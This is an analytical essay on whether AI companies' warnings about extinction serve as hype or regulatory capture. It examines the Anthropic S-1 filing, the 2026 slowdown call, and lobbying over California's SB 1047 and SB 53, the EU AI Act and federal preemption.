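Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, used the word "criti-hype" for the work of technology's critics, not the companies that make it. Entrepreneurs announce that self-driving cars or AI will soon transform society. Some critics believe them but predict that the transformation will bring disasters instead of benefits, which gives the entrepreneurs free publicity. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects this with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, impresses investors with an imaginary "mind-control ray", an uncanny power to make people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds is making much the same claim, which may appeal to advertisers.

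Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that when people in the AI industry warn that their technology could destroy humanity, they are also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful and deserves a huge share of society's resources. In his account, the danger even becomes a reason to build the technology, so that careful people get there before careless ones. He notes that such fears helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

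Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings caused alarm that month, believe what they say, though his post on X called the whole thing a public-relations game. On his account, a warning can work as a sales pitch even if nobody intends it to, so evidence that the researchers are sincere doesn't refute him.

The argument that warnings advertise AI products moves too quickly from power to commercial value. A warning can advertise a product only if the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling" and imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. Nobody would buy a truck for that reason, because catching fire doesn't make it better at carrying things. But an AI that can break into a well-defended network could be very useful to a security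 firm, so some warnings about cyberattacks can also advertise the model. Other warnings have no such appeal, since no customer wants a model that might deceive its owner.

Doctorow thinks investors are buying the more ordinary promise of an AI that can do your job. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says your boss fires you, keeps half your salary and gives the other half to the AI company. If Doctorow is right, the warning that best helps sell AI is about unemployment, which is much closer to a present harm than extinction is. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, which an employer could have read as a description of the product.

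### Rules that help the companies they burden

Companies could also use fear to get regulation that suits them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want to be regulated, because a government can keep out competitors in ways that a company can't.

A safety rule can help a large AI company even if it is expensive to follow. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on the rule, but one with revenue of $20 million spends half and probably closes. If the large developer then makes more than $10 million a year in extra profit from the small one's former customers, it gains more from the rule than it spends.

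Something like this happened after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites initially cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%. Smaller suppliers lost the most, and Google's relative share grew.

Sincere campaigners can help a company that has other motives. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were shut. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) in effect casts the AI industry as the bootlegger, arguing that the industry uses an exaggerated threat of apocalypse to misdirect opposition and regulation.

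But a company's interest in a rule is weak evidence about the danger the rule addresses. In 2009 Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, backed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to catch up with the best-known brand. They may have been right about Philip Morris's motives, but the law addressed a real danger, since cigarettes cause cancer.

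The theory also works only if the cost is much the same for everyone and the rule covers small companies. A rule that exempts them can't protect the largest developers from start-ups, though it might still hurt a mid-sized rival. An executive who frightens politicians also can't be sure which rule they will choose. Sanders and Casar, for example, wanted to ban superintelligence, which would be against the interests of a company that hopes to build it.

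### A fear older than the companies

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The industry has spread the story but didn't invent it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called an "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI existed. He had no degree and no AI company, and he had started out wanting to build superintelligence, as Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*.

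Some founders feared AI before they started their companies. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He sounded similar in a private email to Elon Musk that May, writing that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

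Private messages are some of the best evidence about motive, and Altman's to Musk doesn't read like part of a plan to distract regulators. But Altman wanted Musk's support, and Musk was already known to fear AI, so Altman had a reason to agree with him. Musk has since accused Altman of exploiting that fear.

Academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who have no AI product to sell, also warn of extinction, but they may still benefit from doing so. Ryan Calo, the law professor who wrote the 2016 *Nature* article with Crawford, discussed this in a 2023 essay that The Wire Science republished. He thought most of the scientists who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement were genuinely worried, but added that telling the public AI could end the world is a good way to convince people that your work is important.

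### What resignations show

People can easily say that AI might kill everyone, so it is better evidence that they are sincere when they give something up. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected his refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their shares.

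Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's prediction "absolutely preposterous" but doesn't think Coxon is faking. Hamiel attributes his belief to the culture of the AI labs, which is a better explanation than the insulting title suggests. People who feared AI founded Anthropic, and people who share their fear are more likely to apply for jobs there, so it would be surprising if the staff weren't worried. If employees learned an argument from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had each reached it independently.

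The resignations are therefore good evidence that some insiders are sincere, but they do little to show that those insiders are right. Because the executives stayed, the resignations also show little about whether the executives are sincere.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

Calo also thought companies liked to talk about extinction because addressing it would cost them little. Fixing biased software or cutting energy use takes staff and money, whereas "mitigating" extinction, he predicted, would mean vague white papers, workshops and some donations to computer science departments. The slowdown that the executives called for would cost more than those measures. Amodei published the call on Saturday 12 September, days after Coxon resigned and Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Altman and Musk backed it.

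AI shares fell around the world on the Monday. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4% and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML 6%, while SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report citing CNBC, put SoftBank's fall in Tokyo at 10%.

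The usual way to judge such a fall is to subtract what the share would probably have done anyway. The Nasdaq fell about 0.5% that day. If Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as far as the index, it would have fallen 0.75%, which leaves about 2.5 percentage points. The slowdown call is the obvious explanation, though other news that day could account for part of the remainder.

The falls in share prices count against the idea that executives warn of danger to raise them. But they are a poor test of Seymour's argument, because investors were reacting to the prospect of slower development and its effects on the industry. A company that warns of extinction and keeps building doesn't threaten Nvidia's sales. A better test would be how AI shares moved earlier that week, after Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% but before Amodei asked anyone to slow down. The falls also mostly hit suppliers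 and investors, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded yet.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in January 2026 that talk of doom was scaring people away from investing in AI, so he evidently doesn't think such warnings promote the industry. He has an interest in saying so, but he also has good reason to notice what affects chip sales. The call for a slowdown also brought political trouble. President Trump told an AI conference that the idea of robots taking over the world was "a hoax".

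Amodei took some risk by calling for a slowdown six weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares, but the risk was limited because he was asking everyone to slow down together. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. A joint slowdown might also help the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up. The call is therefore some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but a company would provide much stronger evidence by slowing down while its rivals kept going.

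### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must disclose the main risks to investors' money, and investors who lose money can sue if it left out a serious one. That September, The State of AI observed that extinction had been an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, but the company would now have to describe it in a legal document.

The risk section of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, runs to 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Length is a poor measure of alarm, since the section from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum had 50,400 words and much of Anthropic's covers matters such as computing contracts. But Anthropic's does warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to *Anthropic’s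 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the filing also acknowledges that some people within the company share this concern, and says that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it understates the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since no other company has warned investors of anything comparable, but the warning is milder than Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. If fear of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would presumably have emphasized it more. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the mention of existential risk is only weak evidence that anyone at the company believes in it.

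The filing also warns that Anthropic's public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. Chakravorti's main complaint is that the filing considers the losses AI could cause shareholders but ignores the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills.

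That does neglect present harms, but fear of extinction isn't the reason. A prospectus exists to protect investors, whose shares don't normally lose value because of a Kenyan data worker's trauma. The filing does include present harms that might lower the share value. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that it lists opposition to data centres over land, water and power as a threat to the business.

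### Selling caution

Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company courts business customers by emphasising safety. This differs from the pitch Seymour describes, because the customer is paying for the seller's caution as well as the product's power. A bank that is worried about AI may prefer a supplier that shares its concern. The benefit would go mainly to whichever company looks most careful, which might explain why Anthropic talks about danger more than most of its rivals do.

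The value of that reputation is harder to estimate. A researcher could show purchasing managers the same product with and without a warning about extinction, and ask how much they would pay for it. Investment figures are less informative. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise in investment in 2023. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price, according to the Associated Press, so the warnings hadn't frightened investors away. But by Mowshowitz's account, the company's quarterly revenue had just risen 45% in three months, which is enough to attract investors without the warnings.

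Caution can also lose a company customers. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that the filing warns of customers delaying or abandoning purchases because of the dispute. The refusal may have impressed other customers, but it was costly as advertising. The dispute was also partly about surveillance, one of the present harms that the company's warnings are said to hide.

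### Warning while racing

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic comes from people who think the danger is real. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

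Anthropic's filing supports part of the charge. Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Mills points to Anthropic's admission that models may improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues for the conclusion in its title. The usual defence is that one company stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and would fall only to 9.9% if one careful company closed, because others would continue. The company might reasonably think it could reduce the risk by more than that by staying open and inventing safety methods that its rivals then copy. Someone who believed this could warn of extinction and keep building without hypocrisy.

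But every company in the race can use the same defence, and it always justifies the profitable course. If each believes it is the careful one, together they may raise the risk that each is trying to reduce. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company holds this view sincerely or merely finds it useful, unless the company commits in advance to stopping under certain conditions and then stops when they are met. Anthropic once made unilateral commitments to pause, and the statement's organisers cite its decision to drop them in February 2026.

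## What have companies' warnings done to actual legislation?

Companies' warnings have helped produce a few laws on frontier AI, most of which require companies to publish information. There is little sign that those laws displaced protections against present harms. Lobbying has done more to hold back both kinds of rule, and some of the biggest political spenders are firms and investors who dismiss the risk of extinction.

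### A licence in Washington, an exemption in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. On 20 June *Time* reported that OpenAI had been asking European officials to weaken the AI Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The article drew on records that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules.

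In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would bring legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September OpenAI sent officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3, a precursor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company also wanted legislators to drop an amendment covering any system whose text or images could pass as human work.

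The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither that amendment nor earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of powerful models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

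Part of the white paper concerned present harms. The first draft of the Act treated all AI in employment and education as high-risk, and OpenAI asked for exceptions. Its examples were mild, such as a model that drafts job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. Legislators later added a broader exemption, which Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, thought suited OpenAI's wish to exclude systems that "merely aid" human decisions. A supplier of hiring software could say that its scores merely aid a recruiter. The final Act closes most of this gap, because a system in a listed area always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, as software that ranks applicants generally does.

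The documents are weaker evidence of a smokescreen than they look. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony and more than two months before it released ChatGPT. The paper based its case on the usefulness of OpenAI's products and on the company's own safeguards, not on extinction risk. A company can also want licences for much stronger future systems and light rules for the ones it sells now without contradicting itself. Myers West complained about that combination, and the documents support her complaint.

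Congress never created the licensing agency, and Altman stopped asking for it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before each release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Altman changed direction again on 30 November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. More capable models could explain this change, but not the one in 2025, when Altman asked for less regulation even though models had also become more capable. A more likely reason for the 2025 change is the arrival of a US president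 who disliked AI regulation.

### California's two attempts

In February 2024 a California state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Most of the companies that had warned of catastrophe opposed it, including Google and OpenAI. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill.

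Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill in July, and Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a planned regulatory division and limited the attorney general's power to penalise a company before anyone had been harmed. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Musk backed the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some companies lobbying against it.

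That August, OpenAI supported a different bill that would have required labels on AI-generated images and video. So a company that had warned of extinction backed a rule on a present harm and opposed one on future risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the smokescreen claim were true. However, the labelling bill would have required little change from OpenAI, because it had already begun to label its own images.

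When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, his reasons resembled those of people who think AI safety neglects present harms. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions, and said it could give the public a "false sense of security". A bill on one such harm, discrimination in automated decisions, had failed in the legislature a month earlier. Business groups had lobbied against it, and its author withdrew it after senators narrowed it to employment. SB 1047 may have taken up some of legislators' time, but business opposition is enough to explain why the discrimination bill failed.

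Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which asked much less of companies.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | Mainly for breaches that caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each breach |
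| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Wanted companies that met federal or European rules to count as compliant |
| Result | Vetoed | Signed into law |

Legislators weakened even this bill before it reached the governor. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had also reduced the number of people the law protects. The law covers whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of a serious incident, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify.

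Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena while legislators were considering SB 53, a state safety bill that Encode had supported. The subpoena demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, had been funding its critics. Calvin denied any link to Musk. It is hard to see why a lawsuit over OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about SB 53.

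Anthropic gave up less by endorsing the law than it might seem, since it already published a safety framework and the law would make its rivals do so too. Amodei (2026) gives another reason for such modest requests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that Anthropic and many safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about jobs because policymakers would accept little else. He writes that these measures were "not enough" but seemed to be all that was possible. The three state laws on frontier AI are similarly modest. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

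The warnings helped produce rules on future risk in California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't run AI companies, had campaigned for SB 1047. Some of the companies that issued their own warnings helped keep the rules weak.

### The company that best fits the accusation

Elon Musk's xAI has come closest to doing what critics accuse the whole industry of doing. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and supported SB 1047 the next year. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which covers severe risks, but refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, and called the copyright rules an overreach. That December it sued California over a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on. In 2026 it sued Colorado over the state's law on AI discrimination.

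So xAI accepted obligations on future risk while fighting obligations on present harms. This doesn't show that Musk's warnings were a cover, since he has also fought regulators over cars, rockets and securities without mentioning extinction. The warnings also gained xAI little. The AI Act's copyright duties still apply to xAI even though it didn't sign the code's copyright chapter, and Colorado's legislators said they weakened the law because of its cost to employers, not because of superintelligence.

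### Companies that dismiss the danger

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz rejected the warnings about extinction and lobbied at least as hard as the companies that made them. Meta's Nick Clegg compared alarm about AI to old panics over bicycles and video games. At the Bletchley summit he urged governments not to let speculation about the distant future crowd out nearer problems, such as fake images in elections. This is the distraction claim, and it may have been sincere. It also suited Meta, which releases powerful models for anyone to download, because rules on catastrophic risk could make that harder.

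Meta's record on the nearer problems is mixed, so critics who shared Clegg's priorities could not have relied on its support. In February 2024 it joined other technology companies in promising to detect and label deceptive election content, but the promise was voluntary. In July 2025 it refused to sign any part of the EU's code, including the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, rejects concern about both extinction and AI's present harms. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is mathematics and code, with no goals of its own, and that the fear that it will kill everyone is a superstition. He compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers in Yandle's example. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" together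 as names for a campaign against progress. If his arguments persuaded politicians to stop worrying about extinction, they would have no more reason than before to regulate hiring software.

The French company Mistral also resisted rules on powerful models, without citing the risk of extinction. It lobbied against binding duties for the models' developers while the EU was finishing the AI Act, with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct, which nearly caused the negotiations to fail. Mistral said that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of the models. In principle that would have given more weight to present harms, but it would also have left most of the duties to Mistral's customers.

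Companies can also defeat a rule on a present harm without bringing up the future. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm. Trade groups representing Meta, Google and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Newsom said it was so broad that it might amount to banning the products for minors, and he signed a milder law on companion chatbots the same day.

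### The campaign to override the states

Federal preemption would affect far more rules than any of these bills. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, without setting federal rules in their place. The freeze would have covered laws on deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination as well as frontier AI, though states could have kept general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

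The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the freeze. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would burden American companies and help China overtake them. Their argument was about competition with China and did not involve extinction.

Amodei opposed the freeze in public. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued ten years was far too long given the speed of AI's progress, and that officials could end up with no active oversight. He asked for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the final effort to remove it, mainly because she wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. So concern about present harms probably did more to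 defeat the freeze than concern about extinction, though both were reasons to oppose it.

That autumn Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Both efforts covered laws on frontier AI too. Warning about superintelligence would have been a strange way to support these efforts, since it would have given states a reason to keep regulating.

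Preemption could still lead to crowding out if Congress passed a strict law on catastrophic risk and, in exchange for the industry's support, cancelled every state law on AI. People would then lose protection from biased software in return for protection from a future danger. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. That request alone would leave room for such a trade, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

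### Money in the midterms

The fight over preemption then moved into the 2026 elections. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours a single national framework for AI over state laws. By the end of the year it had raised about $125 million, with Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman among its main donors. Brockman gave as an individual, not on OpenAI's behalf. Meta separately put $65 million into committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless there are strong federal rules.

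On those figures, the two campaigns for lighter regulation had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given. Public First Action also had other donors, so the gap between the two sides was probably smaller. Even so, it is hard to see fear of extinction as the industry's main political tool, because most of this money came from people and companies who wanted politicians to be less afraid of AI.

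Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. In one advertisement, the group attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration officers use. An industry-funded group thus used worries about surveillance, a present harm, against the sponsor of a law on future risk. The group presumably chose this subject because voters are more likely to have opinions about immigration raids than about safety frameworks.

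Spending like this can affect legislation without changing what the public thinks. A state legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, whether it concerns hiring or superintelligence. The effect would be very hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that legislators were afraid to write.

### Anthropic's draft bill

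In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. The bill allows an unusually direct comparison between the company's public warnings and its private requests.

In June, Anthropic published a framework for regulating frontier AI. According to The Decoder, it included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could pick the most lenient one. The framework would also have let the government block risky models. Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

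The October draft was weaker on several of these points. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and that the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The draft's thresholds for a catastrophe were much the same as those in the FRONTIER Act.

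*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to its developer and users, but Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that speeds up AI research.

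Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready. Cimino admitted the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says he thinks a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept, even if it would prefer something stronger.

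Hashim attributes the draft's weakness to Anthropic protecting itself from a hostile government. That is plausible. The Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk in February, and it might well want a judge to stand between it and the officials who could block its models. But it means that a company that considers AI an existential risk asked Congress for a law that would make some of AI's dangers harder to control.

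The draft would have left state laws on civil rights and child safety alone. This counts against the smokescreen claim, because a company that wanted to use extinction warnings to get rid of rules on present harms would probably not have exempted those laws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June the company had also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net for workers displaced by AI. But it was the framework on catastrophic risk that the company turned into a draft bill, which mildly supports the critics.

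### Amodei's speed limit and Sacks's reply

Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace of development. VandeHei and Allen report that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training and releases. Amodei still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

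David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, but he said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally gain from lighter rules, so he has a stake in the outcome just as Amodei does, though his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

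It depends on whom the law would cover. SB 53's strictest requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. If Congress kept such an exemption, the law would not cover most of the models Sacks mentions. The drawback is that some of those models may be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter.

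The waiting period is also a poor way to hold back competitors. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally strong one on 1 March. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic could start using its model for research on 1 April and the rival on 30 May, so Anthropic's lead would still be about two months. If the rule covered only models much stronger than anything before them, the rival might not have to wait, and Anthropic would lose its lead. The audits and resident evaluators fit Sacks's argument better, since they would burden a company just large enough to be covered the most.

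Sacks treats the companies' self-interest as a reason to reject the rules, but some people who share his suspicion conclude that somebody else should write them. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

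The companies' warnings have not led to legislation. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Three days later, ABC News reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The warnings may have irritated the people they were meant to persuade. In October, Curi (2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*) found that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

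Amodei has backed his proposals with some action. He says Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The September call lacked this kind of unilateral step, although six weeks is not long and outsiders can't tell whether other problems contributed to the delay.

### What outsiders can see of lobbying

Researchers who study AI lobbying have mostly worried about companies getting weak rules or none. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts mainly feared that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or get rules that emphasised some goals over others. The last fear is close to the claim that safety concern distracts from present harms.

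In 15 of the 17 interviews, the expert mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academics in 10. These counts reflect what a small group of informed people worry about and don't measure how often companies succeed. An expert who mentioned agenda-setting could have had in mind a company that hypes the risk of extinction or one that mocks it, since both are ways to set an agenda.

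Safety advocates have tried to set the agenda too. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared the advisers would focus politicians on the risk of extinction. The programme's defenders said Congress badly needed technical expertise and the advisers worked for the offices that had chosen them. Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, so this was not company lobbying, but its main funder had invested in Anthropic.

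*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, observes that in recent decades large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep out competitors, and have more often exploited existing ones. This counts against Sacks. The fights over SB 1047 and preemption fit the pattern, since the largest companies mostly wanted fewer obligations. The paper also predicts that many other industries, such as health care, finance and law, would press a regulator for protection from AI.

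Lobbying disclosures suggest that companies outside the technology industry are already lobbying on AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Only about a fifth of them worked for the technology industry. A bank or hospital chain that uses AI to make decisions has more to fear from a law on discrimination than from one on superintelligence, and it can oppose the discrimination law without talking about extinction.

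The disclosures can't show how much of this effort concerned future risks. An American lobbying report gives the total spent in a quarter and lists the subjects and bills, but doesn't break down the spending among them or include the client's position. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and its reports would look much the same whether it had lobbied for licences or against them. *Time* reported in April 2024 that AI companies which called for regulation in public tended to ask congressional staff for permissive or voluntary rules in private, but it had to rely on what the staff remembered.

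Lobbying records are better in Europe than in America. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. The Commission also keeps notes of many such meetings and has to consider requests to release them, which is how Perrigo obtained OpenAI's white paper. America's freedom of information law does not cover Congress, so the public learned about Anthropic's draft only because someone leaked it.

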